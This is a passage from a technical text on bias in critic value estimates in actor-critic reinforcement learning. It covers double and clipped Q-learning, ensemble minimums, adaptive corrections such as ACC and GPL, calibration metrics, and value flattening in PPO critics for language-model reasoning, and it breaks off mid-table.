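*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) compared critic estimates with discounted returns for SAC, a distributional version of SAC and a new method, STAC, on nine control tasks. STAC's critic predicts a standard deviation as well as a value, and STAC subtracts β times that standard deviation from the critic's targets. Özalp varied β from 0 to 0.5. On five tasks, scores were worse when the estimates tended to be too high. On Humanoid, for example, the final score was 5,624 with β = 0 and 8,407 with β = 0.125.

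On the other four tasks, scores fell when the estimates were too low. On LunarLander, where a craft has to land in strong wind, the score fell from 266 with no subtraction to −78 with β = 0.5. A positive offset is therefore not enough reason to lower the estimates. Özalp's error curves are only approximate, because the test switched off the policy's randomness and left out the entropy bonuses.

Some studies that claim to reduce overestimation don't compare estimates with returns. Hwang and Hong (2025), in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods*, plotted the average value in the training targets on Ant. DDPG's values were far higher than those of the other methods, but its final score was 303, compared with 3,541 for a version that uses the lower of two critics' estimates. An agent with the highest estimates and a very low score is almost certainly overestimating, but we can't tell by how much without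 returns. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, plain DDPG scored 11,660, higher than the two-critic version's 10,279.

Large offsets aren't inevitable. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) trained actors and critics on continuous-time control problems, including some with a known true value. The study compared that value with the critic's estimate and the returns from simulating the actor. The critic and the simulated returns generally matched well. The true value can also expose errors in the simulation, such as those caused by overly long time steps.

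### Other causes of a positive offset

A critic can overestimate returns because it lags behind a policy that has got worse. In the endless task with a reward of 1 per step, the true value is 100. If the policy suddenly starts earning only 0.8 per step, the true value drops to 80 and the offset jumps to +20. The critic's next target is 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8, so even a complete update of every state removes just 1% of the gap. Halving the gap takes 69 such updates, and a slow target network makes it take longer. If the policy is improving, lag makes the critic underestimate.

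**Too many updates per sample** can cause overestimation. When training reuses a small amount of data many times, the critic can fit chance events in it. Its errors then become larger, and the actor has more of them to exploit. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with SAC on Ant, described in the previous section, the average error grew with the number of updates per environment step, which fits this explanation.

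**Actions absent from the data.** A critic has to extrapolate to actions it has never trained on, and the actor will favour those with high estimates. Lin and colleagues attribute most of TD-MPC2's error to this. The planner collects the data, so the replay buffer may contain few of the actions the actor would choose.

In one example, a small map has two end points, and the critic overrates one of them. When the agent starts on the left, its planner looks one step ahead and finds the best reward, so the agent never visits the overrated end. The critic's error therefore remains, and when the agent later starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse end. An agent that followed only the critic would have gone to the overrated end earlier and discovered the mistake.

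To test their explanation, the researchers trained the actor to stay close to the planner's recorded actions. This greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks and more than doubled the average score across the humanoid tasks. The result supports their explanation, but the training also changed the policy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the missing actions. Training entirely from stored data is a more extreme case, because there is no new experience to correct the critic.

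Estimates can exceed returns because the environment has changed since training. A worn motor, a new software version or a different group of users can lower the returns while the critic stays the same. If the average reward in the endless task falls from 1 to 0.9, a previously perfect critic will show an offset of +10, even though nothing was wrong with its training.

### Testing for each cause

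The simplest test is to run the same frozen actor and critic in the original environment. If the offset disappears there, the environment has changed. If that environment is no longer available, the tester can repeat stored actions from matching states and check whether the rewards and next states still follow the pattern in the stored data.

To check for lag, the tester should first look at the returns of recent checkpoints. If they haven't fallen, lag can't explain a positive offset. If they have, the tester can hold the actor fixed and keep training the critic on new episodes from that actor. A lagging critic's estimates will gradually approach the returns. Fujimoto and colleagues fixed the actor this way in their Hopper experiment, though to study whether the estimates converged rather than to test for lag. A shrinking offset doesn't prove lag, because holding the actor fixed also stops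 it from finding new errors in the critic, and the new episodes supply any actions that were missing.

An independently trained critic can help identify maximisation bias. In the example with ten equally good actions, a second set of estimates with independent errors would value the chosen action correctly on average, because those errors did not affect the choice. The tester should give the second critic its own initial weights, training episodes and targets, and never use it to train the actor. Ideally, it trains alongside the first from the start, so that both lag equally. If the first critic then gives the actor's actions higher estimates than the second does, the difference measures how far the actor has exploited the first critic's errors. Deep Double Q-learning, which the next section covers, uses a similar idea during training.

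Fujimoto and colleagues found that in actor-critic training the target network was too similar to the main critic to give an independent estimate, so it can't replace a second critic. TD3's two critics are a better starting point because the actor learns only from the first. But they share a replay buffer and training targets, so they are not fully independent, and a small difference between them doesn't rule out maximisation bias.

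Even fully separate critics can make the same mistake. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) divides a critic's error into random noise, which differs between critics and averages to zero, and a systematic part that remains when many critics are averaged. A second critic can reveal only the noise that the actor has exploited, so agreement between critics doesn't show that they are accurate. *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) reports better scores and less disagreement between critics, but neither result measures how far the estimates were from the returns.

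If the replay buffer may lack the actions the actor would choose, the tester can compare the offset at those actions with the offset at the stored actions. From each stored state, the tester takes either the stored action or the actor's action, then lets the actor finish the episode. A larger offset at the actor's actions suggests that the critic's estimates are accurate for actions in the data but too high for the ones the actor chooses.

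However, the critic's error at logged actions can be nearly as large as its error at the actions the actor would choose. Suppose the critic is 12 too high at every action the actor would choose, and it fits the stored transitions exactly. Its value for each logged action then includes the value of the actor's next action, discounted by 0.99, so it is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 too high. Noisy returns could easily hide the difference of 0.12.

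The average Bellman error gives a clearer signal because it uses one transition instead of a whole episode. The tester should average the signed errors and use the main critic on both sides of the Bellman equation. In this example, the average is zero on the stored transitions and +0.12 on new transitions collected using the actor's actions. If it is also positive on recently stored transitions, the critic hasn't yet fitted the data it has, which suggests lag.

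To check whether too many updates contribute to the offset, the tester can make two copies of the agent at an early checkpoint and continue training both, with fewer updates per environment step for one. If that copy develops a smaller offset, the number of updates is probably part of the cause. Another check, which takes less compute, is to compare squared Bellman errors on training transitions with those on transitions from the same source that were held out of training. A much larger error on the held-out transitions suggests that the critic has fitted chance events in the training data.

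In the table, "reasoned" means that the expected result follows from how critics learn and doesn't come from an experiment that used the test for this purpose.

| Suspected cause | Follow-up test | Result that supports it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximisation bias | Score the actor's actions with an independently trained critic | The first critic's estimates are higher than the second's | Reasoned, from the theory behind Double Q-learning |
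| Lagging critic | Hold the actor fixed and keep training the critic | Returns fell recently, and the offset now shrinks | Published for convergence on Hopper; reasoned for lag |
| Too many updates per sample | Continue training two copies with different numbers of updates | Fewer updates lead to a smaller offset | Published for separate SAC runs on Ant; reasoned for copies of one agent |
| Actions absent from the data | Compare the actor's actions with logged actions | The offset or average Bellman error is higher at the actor's actions | Reasoned; Lin and colleagues' experiment supports the cause |
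| Changed environment | Run the same actor and critic in the original environment | The offset disappears there | Reasoned |

More than one test may give a positive result, because the causes reinforce each other. Missing data and repeated updates make the critic's errors larger, the actor shifts toward actions the critic overestimates, and the policy may then get worse faster than the critic's estimates adjust. The most useful evidence then comes from making each change on its own and comparing how much it reduces the offset.

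## Correcting an upward bias without creating a downward one

Most corrections for maximisation bias lower the critic's training targets. How much to lower them depends on the task, the stage of training and the size of the critic's errors, which nobody knows in advance. A correction that suits one agent can therefore make another underestimate its returns.

### Choosing with one critic and valuing with another

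Double Q-learning, which Van Hasselt introduced in 2010, trains two sets of estimates. The algorithm builds a target for the first set by picking the next action with the first set and valuing it with the second. The sets swap roles when the algorithm updates the second.

A second set of estimates with independent errors gives the correct value of the chosen action on average. But the target is still too low whenever the agent uses the first set to choose and picks an action that isn't the best. In the previous section's example, where the two true values are 1 apart and the errors are up to ±1, the agent picks the worse action one time in eight, so the target averages 0.125 below the best action's value.

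Such shortfalls can hold an agent back for a long time. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and γ = 0.99. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 per step, which is worth 110, or leave for a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, which is worth 100. Each estimate has a random error of up to ±1, which should be harmless because the two choices differ in value by 10.

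But the value of staying depends on what the agent will do next time. If the critic values the first state at 100.16, staying appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, while leaving is worth 100. The errors can easily reverse a gap of 0.26, so the algorithm picks staying only 62% of the time. An agent that chooses this way earns 100.16 on average, so the estimate leads to the behaviour that makes it accurate.

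| Estimate for the first state | How often the algorithm picks staying |
|---|---|
| 100.16 | 62.2% |
| 101.16 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

On average, an update leaves all three estimates unchanged, but only the last is optimal. Ren and colleagues compare the other two to saddle points, where an optimiser can stall without being permanently stuck. They also show that clipped double Q-learning, the version most actor-critic methods use, has the same problem in a slightly modified example.

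The offset in this example depends on which policy the tester runs. An agent that keeps making the noisy choice has an offset of zero. An agent that compares 100.26 with 100 without further noise always stays and earns 110, so its offset is about −10.

### Taking the lower of two critics

In actor-critic training, separating the choice of an action from its valuation doesn't lower the targets enough. Fujimoto and colleagues gave each of two critics its own actor and used the other critic's estimate in each critic's target. This reduced overestimation on Hopper and Walker2d but didn't eliminate it. The critics learn from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates, so their errors are related. In some states, the other critic's estimate is even higher than that of the critic the actor was trained to maximise.

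Their solution was to cap one estimate with the other, which means using the lower of the two:

y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′))

Clipped double Q-learning, which TD3 uses to compute its targets, takes the lower of two critics' estimates, so the target can never be higher than the one the first critic would produce alone.

It can easily be too low, however. Suppose two independent estimates X and Y are both right on average, with true value μ and normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them:

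min(X, Y) = ½(X + Y − |X − Y|)

The sum X + Y averages 2μ. The difference X − Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 2σ². For any normal variable D with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average absolute value is

E|D| = 2 ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dx = s√(2/π)

Setting s = σ√2 gives E|X − Y| = 2σ/√π, and therefore

E[min(X, Y)] = ½(2μ − 2σ/√π) = μ − σ/√π ≈ μ − 0.56σ

*Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (He and Hou, 2020) derives this result and measures the bias. On a simulated Ant robot, DDPG overestimated values and TD3 underestimated them, with each measurement based on 50 episodes.

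Bootstrapping can turn a small shortfall into a large one. If σ = 1 in every state and each update brings new independent errors, every target loses another 0.99 × 0.56. The total shortfall approaches 0.56/(1 − 0.99) = 56, against a true value of 100.

Real critics don't meet the assumptions behind this figure. As *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, the two critics' errors are neither independent nor zero on average. If the errors have a correlation of ρ and both critics are too high by c on average, the same derivation gives

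E[min(X, Y)] = μ + c − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the minimum removes only 0.18. If c is larger than that, the target is still too high. So the same rule can overcorrect in one agent and undercorrect in another.

The reduction also differs between states. Suppose two states are both worth 100, but the critics' independent errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the first state and 5 in the second. The minimum averages 99.4 in the first and 97.2 in the second. Fujimoto and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it steers the agent towards states whose values the critics estimate more precisely. But it also steers the agent away from unfamiliar states, which may be better.

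### Controlling the bias with more critics

Taking the minimum over more critics lowers the target further. REDQ therefore trains N critics but takes the minimum over only M of them, drawn at random for each update.

Chen and colleagues analyse a version with a finite set of actions, whose target is r + γ maxₐ minⱼ Qʲ(s′, a), with j running over the M selected critics. They assume that the errors average zero and are independent, and that for each action they have the same distribution in every critic. Let Z be the target minus the target that the true values would give. Their theorem has four parts:

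1. For a given M, the average of Z doesn't depend on N.
2. With M = 1, the average of Z is zero or positive.
3. Increasing M never raises the average of Z.
4. If the errors have an upper limit, a large enough M makes the average of Z negative.

The first part holds because any M critics are statistically interchangeable with any other M, regardless of how many critics the algorithm trains. The second part is ordinary maximisation bias. The third part holds because adding a critic to the set can lower the set's minimum but never raise it.

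The number of critics, N, affects only variance. Averaging over more critics gives the actor a steadier signal. Chen and colleagues prove that if the target averages over all possible groups of M critics, its variance falls to zero as N grows.

The theorem doesn't give the best M. The table shows the average error in the highest minimum when all actions are equally good and the errors are uniform between −1 and +1.

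| Critics compared (M) | Two actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.82 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.46 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +0.19 |
| 4 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.73 | −0.50 |

Taking the minimum over two critics gives nearly the right correction when there are two actions, but ten actions require four critics. Actions in a continuous space can't be counted this way, so researchers have to find M, the number of critics in the minimum, by experiment. On Ant, Chen and colleagues got the best overall results with M = 2. They also tried fractional values such as 1.5, where half the updates use one critic and half use two. When M was too large, the critic became so pessimistic that learning was difficult. Taking the minimum over the whole ensemble caused a rapidly growing negative bias once the ensemble had more than three critics.

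### Deep Double Q-learning on 57 Atari games

Double DQN only partly implements double Q-learning, because its second set of estimates comes from the target network, a delayed copy of the main one. Nagarajan and colleagues returned to the original idea by training two sets of estimates, each with its own loss and its own batches of data. Both sets come from one network that splits into two outputs at the last layer. Each output's target uses the other output's value for the chosen action.

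Double DQN and Deep Double Q-learning were compared on 57 games, with five seeds per game and 50 million training steps. Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Deep Double Q-learning usually overestimated too, but by less than Double DQN in 42 games, and it scored higher in 47. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, its score was 31% higher on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player's score is 1.

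The researchers also varied how much of the network the two sets of estimates share.

| Shared parts | Bias | Overall gain over Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the output layer | Usually positive | 31% |
| Only the early, image-processing layers | Lower, often negative | 32% |
| Nothing | Lowest, often negative | 23% |

One possible reason for the negative bias is that the tested agent acts on the average of the two sets of estimates, which is less noisy than either one. The agent may therefore choose better actions than the ones used to compute the training targets, as in the example where the agent earned 110 and the critic predicted 100.16.

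In another experiment, on 11 games, each set of estimates had its own replay buffer. This brought the standard version's bias closer to zero but lowered its score slightly. In the version with fully separate networks, using separate buffers reduced the bias further and made the score much worse.

Deep Double Q-learning updates its network every eight steps, while Double DQN does so every four. Fewer updates alone could slow the build-up of overestimation, so Nagarajan and colleagues also tested this explanation. When Deep Double Q-learning updated every four steps, it still overestimated less than Double DQN on the 11 games, although its score fell. Halving the frequency of Double DQN's updates didn't improve its performance in a test on all 57 games with three seeds.

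*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) likewise controls how closely two sets of estimates are related. Changing the fraction of data the two sets share moves the bias smoothly from negative to positive. *Action Candidate Based Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (2021) controls the bias more coarsely, by limiting the next action to a shortlist and varying the shortlist's length.

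### Whether less bias means a better policy

The main Atari comparison suggests that reducing overestimation helps. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) suggests the same. Its critic predicts a distribution of returns and discards the highest values from its targets, and performance fell substantially without that step.

The versions of Deep Double Q-learning that overestimated least did not score highest, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation doesn't necessarily improve performance. Their experiments can't isolate the effect of bias, because separate networks and buffers also change how well the agent learns each set of estimates. For example, separate buffers leave each set with half the data.

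A simpler experiment changes only how the target combines two critics. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning* (Turcato, Sinigaglia and colleagues, 2024) replaced TD3's minimum with the maximum, the average or a randomly chosen critic, using ten seeds per task. The minimum scored best on Ant, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, and the maximum scored worst. The order was reversed on Reacher and Swimmer. The average and the random choice generally scored in between.

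In a small decision problem, whether optimistic or pessimistic value estimates help depends on whether the uncertain option is worth taking. The agent can stop and earn nothing, or continue and receive a random reward of μ ± 5. In 60 runs with μ = +1, the agent trained on minimums, which make its estimates pessimistic, struggled to learn that continuing is better. With μ = −1, the agent trained on maximums, which make its estimates optimistic, struggled to learn to stop.

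Fujimoto and colleagues argue that underestimation is "far preferable" to overestimation, because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread the error through its policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also considers underestimation usually less dangerous, because it may only slow improvement. However, low estimates for the actions the actor does take still enter the training targets, which is how REDQ's negative bias grew when M was too large.

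An agent soon tries an action whose value it overestimates, but it avoids one whose value it underestimates and so collects little data that could correct the estimate. Li, Wang and colleagues discuss this problem as "pessimistic underexploration", a term from earlier work by Ciosek and colleagues.

The usual offset test can miss an underestimated action. Suppose action A is worth 7 and the critic estimates 7, while action B is worth 9 and the critic estimates 6. The agent always takes A, so the measured offset is zero. Only forcing the agent to take B, as in the ranking test described earlier, would reveal the error.

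Experiments with small actors suggest that pessimism can hold agents back. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights without changing the critics. Scores fell, and the critics' estimates were lower than the standard agent's. The smaller the actor that collected the data, the worse a full-sized actor trained on that data performed, so data quality was part of the problem.

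The low estimates alone don't prove underestimation, because the comparison was with the standard agent's estimates, not with returns. A small actor earns lower returns, so even a perfect critic would give it lower values. Stronger evidence is that using the average or maximum of the two critics' estimates, instead of the minimum, often restored much of the lost performance. On one hopping task, some small actors then did better than the full-sized actor trained with the minimum.

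An agent can also explore optimistically while its critic learns from cautious targets. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) combines pessimistic estimates with two actors that explore optimistically. Li, Wang and colleagues train a family of policies in which each policy's target subtracts β times the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, with β ranging from zero upward. The agent collects data using only the policies in the lower part of that range.

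Optimistic targets can also speed up learning. In the noise experiment from the previous section, *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* found that the upward-biased targets converged faster.

Large positive offsets are often associated with poor learning, but once the bias is moderate, the best setting depends on the task. A lower offset therefore does not reliably predict a better policy across tasks. An offset can justify trying a correction, but the returns are needed to tell whether it helped.

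### Adjusting the correction during training

If no fixed correction suits every task, the algorithm can measure the bias as it trains and adjust. Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with realised returns. Their method, ACC, compares the critic's estimates with the discounted returns from the agent's own recent training episodes and adjusts a parameter β:

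β_new = β_old + step size × (average of return minus estimate) / (typical size of the difference)

Raising β makes the targets higher. If the estimates are above the returns, β falls and the targets come down.

ACC was applied mainly to truncated quantile critics (TQC), an extension of SAC. Each of TQC's five critics predicts a range of possible returns as a list of numbers. TQC pools the lists and drops the highest numbers before building the target. ACC sets how many numbers TQC drops per critic, between 0 and 5. TD3's critics don't predict such lists, so ACC's parameter β instead sets how much each critic's target relies on its own estimate versus the minimum of the two critics' estimates.

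ACC starts adjusting β after 25,000 steps. It then updates β each time an episode ends at least 1,000 steps after the last update, using slightly more than 5,000 recent state-action pairs on average. With a step size of 0.1, an average difference of −4 and a typical difference of 8, β falls by only 0.05, so TQC drops 2.55 numbers per critic instead of 2.5. Because β changes slowly, the noise in individual returns has little effect on the targets.

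Across six simulated control tasks, the number of values dropped settled at very different levels and sometimes changed during training, but it was similar between runs on the same task. No single fixed setting did well on every task, while ACC matched the best fixed setting for each.

ACC's value errors, averaged over the six tasks, were also lower than those of the fixed settings. Dorka and colleagues recorded each estimate before the critic could train on that step, which made the comparison fairer. They left out the last 100 steps of episodes that reached the time limit, but this doesn't fully remove the error from cutting returns off there. In the endless task from earlier sections, a perfect critic would still appear about 4 too high on average over the remaining 900 steps. This probably affects the comparison between methods less than the measured size of the errors.

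Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), introduced in Cetin and Celiktutan's *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also adjusts its correction during training, but without using returns. It subtracts β times the average distance between the critics' estimates. For two critics and β = 0.5, this is the formula for the minimum derived above, so clipped double Q-learning is a special case. Cetin and Celiktutan used returns only in a preliminary experiment, where the bias of two SAC variants differed between tasks, stages of training and random seeds.

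GPL sets β from the errors that critic training already computes, so the adjustment adds almost no computation. The method relies on the assumption that the critic's estimates for stored actions are right on average. Under that assumption, targets that are higher than those estimates on average are biased upward, and GPL raises β in response. This adjustment alternates with the updates to the actor and critic, so it happens far more often than ACC's.

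GPL's assumption fails when the targets share the critic's bias. In the previous section's example, the critic was 12 too high at the actor's actions and had fitted the stored data exactly, so its estimates for stored actions and its targets were both 11.88 too high. GPL would measure no difference between them and leave β unchanged, while ACC would detect the error by comparing the estimates with returns. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that bias in the early targets can spread to the critic, but report that the method worked well from different starting levels of bias.

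GPL reached 5,000 points on Humanoid within 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than SAC. Letting the actor be more optimistic early in training raised GPL's average score on 12 tasks with camera images from 720 to 744. The method GPL builds on averaged 671 on the same tasks.

Both methods adjust a single number for the whole critic. They can move the average bias towards zero, but if the critic's estimates are too high on stairs and too low on flat ground, no single setting will fix both.

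### Correcting the estimates after training

After training, the tester can correct the critic's output directly. The simplest way is to subtract the measured offset from every estimate. If the error changes with the size of the estimate, a straight line fitted to the returns, such as 25 + 0.5q from the calibration example, works better.

A monotone map is more flexible. It can follow any curve that never falls as the estimate rises. To fit one, the tester sorts the estimates and merges neighbouring groups whose average returns are in the wrong order. Suppose four equally large groups have these averages:

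| Average estimate | Average return | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 30 | 28 |
| 30 | 26 | 28 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |

The middle groups are out of order, so both take their joint average of 28. With only a few episodes, such a map can easily fit noise. Fitting a straight line reduces this risk, and just subtracting the offset reduces it further.

None of these corrections changes what the agent does. The actor is a separate network, and correcting the critic's output doesn't change the actor's weights. An agent without an actor, such as DQN, would also choose the same actions as before, because a strictly increasing map preserves the order of the action values, as in the calibration example. If the map has flat parts, it can create ties but can't reverse the order.

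Further training with the corrected critic wouldn't fix a wrong order either. The actor follows the slope of the estimate with respect to the action, and for any smooth map f, the slope of f(Q) is f′(Q) times the slope of Q. If f is a rising straight line, the correction changes only the size of the actor's step in TD3 or DDPG.

Fitting a separate map for each room or type of terrain doesn't help the agent choose between actions, because all the actions in a state go through the same map. A map that treats actions differently could change their order, but fitting it requires returns from runs where the agent was forced to take actions it wouldn't have chosen.

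The correction does matter when another component uses the critic's estimates. A planner, for example, adds predicted rewards to the critic's estimate of the return that follows. Suppose one plan earns 10 and leads to a state estimated at 60, and another earns nothing and leads to a state estimated at 75. Ignoring discounting, the second plan scores higher, 75 to 70. Correcting each estimate q to 25 + 0.5q changes the estimates to 55 and 62.5, so the first plan scores higher, 65 to 62.5.

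### Testing the corrected critic on new episodes

A tester who subtracts the offset and then scores the same episodes again will find an offset of exactly zero with any critic, simply because of the arithmetic. Correcting with a least-squares line has the same problem, since the corrected estimates always have an offset of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 on the episodes used to fit the line.

The tester can use new episodes to measure how much error remains. In the earlier example, 50 episodes gave an offset of +4 with a standard error of 1.70. After the tester subtracts 4, the corrected critic's true offset could still be 1.70 in either direction. A new test with 50 episodes adds its own standard error of 1.70, so even after a correct adjustment, the measured offset will typically differ from zero by up to about √(1.70² + 1.70²) = 2.4.

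If episodes are hard to collect, the tester can split them into five groups, keeping each episode whole, then fit the correction on four groups and test it on the fifth, repeating until every group has been used for testing. This checks the fitting procedure, and the tester can then fit the final correction to all the episodes.

The returns ACC uses are training data too, so a final test of its critic needs separate episodes. If the tester adjusts the map again after seeing the result, another test with new episodes is needed. A correction is specific to one checkpoint and one environment, because more training or a change in the task alters both the estimates and the returns.

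## Agents whose return is success or failure

Many agents receive a single reward at the end of an episode. It is 1 if a mathematical answer is right, a program passes its tests or a robot puts the cup on the shelf, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the true value of a state is then the probability that the policy will succeed from there. If a critic estimates 0.7, about seven in ten continuations from that state should succeed.

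A value estimate can be read as a probability of success only if γ is 1. With γ = 0.95, a guaranteed success 20 steps away has a value of only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the tester has to compare the estimates with discounted returns instead of success rates.

In language-model reasoning, the value of adding a token is the value of the longer text, so the token's advantage is the change in the probability of success. A tester who measures values at several points in a response also learns how much the text between them raised or lowered that probability.

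### How much one outcome reveals

The return is the same at every step of such an episode. A response of 2,000 tokens gives 2,000 differences between estimate and return but only one outcome, which can't show where the response went wrong. To find out, the tester has to run continuations from intermediate states. If the true probability of success is p, the success rate over K independent continuations has a standard error of

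√(p(1 − p)/K)

For p = 0.5, this is √(0.25/16) = 0.125 with 16 continuations and √(0.25/256) ≈ 0.031 with 256.

| Continuations per state | Standard error at p = 0.5 | 95% interval | Standard error of the change between two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Uninformative | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.125 | ±0.25 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 0.031 | ±0.06 | 0.044 |

Sixteen continuations are usually enough to distinguish a promising state from a hopeless one. Detecting a change in success probability from 0.5 to 0.6 is much harder, and a test with 256 continuations from each state would still miss it more than a third of the time.

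The standard error formula is misleading when the success rate is near 0 or 1. If all 16 continuations fail, the estimated standard error is zero, even though a state with a 5% chance of success would fail all 16 times in 44% of such samples. The Wilson interval, which Li, Yan and colleagues use to decide when to stop sampling, runs from 0 to 0.19 in this case.

Continuations are slow to run for agents that reason before every action. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a language model with 4 billion parameters takes 3 to 6 seconds per step. In a 30-step task, 256 continuations from one state would take between 6 and 13 hours if run one after another. ProAct saves time by letting a random policy finish the episodes. This gives the random policy's value, so these continuations can't replace the agent's own in a test of its critic.

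### Brier score and expected calibration error

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability q and the outcome R:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − Rᵢ)²

For outcomes of 0 or 1 it is simply the square of the RMSE from earlier sections. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a calibration plot to one number. The tester sorts the predictions into groups and averages the gap between mean prediction and success rate, weighting each group by its size:

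ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) |q̄ₖ − R̄ₖ|

Lower is better for both. Suppose half the states in a test have a 70% chance of success and the other half have 30%.

| Critic | Predictions for the two halves | Offset | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Constant | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Perfect | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The constant critic has a perfect ECE although it can't tell a good state from a bad one, so ECE is never enough on its own. The Brier score penalises both faults. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, write it as the sum of two parts:

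E[(q − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)]

Here η is the success rate among all states that receive the prediction q. The first part is the calibration error, which is 0.04 for the exaggerating critic and zero for the others. The second part shrinks as the critic better separates likely successes from likely failures, but because outcomes are partly random, it is 0.21 even for the perfect critic.

Brier scores from tasks with different success rates aren't directly comparable. A critic that always predicts the overall success rate p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a rate of 50% and 0.09 for 90%. In each task, a critic needs a lower score than this to improve on predicting the success rate every time.

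ECE is biased upward in small tests because it uses the absolute value of each group's gap, so chance gaps in different groups can't cancel. With ten independent outcomes per group and a true success rate of 50%, a perfect critic has an expected ECE of 0.12. Here too, the number of episodes matters more than the number of steps.

### Why language-model critics become flat

Two earlier methods address poor critics. *VinePPO* (2024) replaces the critic's estimates during training with the results of extra continuations from intermediate points in each response, which takes a lot of compute when responses are long. Value-calibrated PPO, from *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), keeps the critic but first trains it on realised returns while the policy is fixed. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), Liang, Tang and colleagues pretrain every critic they compare in this way for 50 steps.

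Large-scale sampling has since shown how little some PPO critics learn about progress within a response. *Hista and Numca* (2026) compares critics with sampled values for states from several kinds of reasoning task, and finds that PPO's estimates regularly degenerate into a simple baseline with no useful guidance. Li, Yan and colleagues call the problem value flattening, and trace it partly to the training loss. With λ = 1, every position in a response has the same target, the final outcome R. If v̄ is the average of the T estimates vₜ, the loss is

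(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation in the estimates within a response, even if the variation is correct. Suppose the chance of success is 0.8 in the first half of a response and 0.2 after a mistake in the middle. The correct estimates have a loss of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 whether the final answer is right or wrong, while a flat estimate of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25.

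*TPPO* shows that, with unlimited data, the true values would still minimise the average loss. Other responses would continue from the same first half, and most would succeed. But a language model rarely produces the same long text twice, so the critic usually trains on one outcome per state and has to generalise from similar states. The penalty therefore matters most when data are limited.

The researchers' other explanation is redundancy. Neighbouring states differ by a single token, and the critic's internal representations of them are nearly identical, so their updates point in similar directions and pull the estimates together. Flattening also appeared in FrozenLake, a small maze game with holes to avoid, where the researchers could compare the critic's estimates with the true values. As they enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the estimates became smoother and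 less accurate.

SP³O trains the critic at only a few widely spaced positions in each response: 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The actor still learns from every token. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the critic's squared error was 36%, 11% and 21% lower than with PPO at the three main positions. These errors exclude the average error over each response, so they measure how well the critic follows changes within it.

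| Critic training, 4-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Every token (PPO) | 37.6% |
| Three random positions | 36.6% |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.7% |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, plus 95% in long responses | 45.6% |

Training at three random positions gave no improvement, even though it also limits the variance penalty to three estimates. How the positions are spaced and how much of the response they cover therefore seem to matter more than how many there are. Leaving out the extra position near the end lowered accuracy only to 44.1%, but repetitive output rose from 1.1% to 18.3%. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method's gain over PPO was smaller, from 48.5% to 50.5%.

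During PPO training, the critic became better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but its estimates varied less within each response. Explained variance over all tokens can rise in such a case, so a test that relies on it can miss this flattening. The tester should also compare changes in the estimate with changes in the measured success rate within single responses.

### When the estimate moves the wrong way

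The TPPO paper tests whether a PPO critic's estimates rise and fall with measured success rates on an 8-billion-parameter model. At five checkpoints, it samples eight responses to each of 64 prompts and runs 128 continuations from nine points in every response. Between neighbouring points, the critic did no better than chance at matching the direction of change in the success rate, with agreement of 50.3% at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last.

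In one response, a correct step led to the false claim that an equation had only one solution. The measured probability of success fell by 0.992 across the mistake, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. The table combines these two changes with made-up starting values. The response fails, so at λ = 1 each advantage is zero minus the value.

| Source of the values | Value before the mistake | Value after | Advantage before | Advantage after |
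|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 1.000 | 0.008 | −1.000 | −0.008 |
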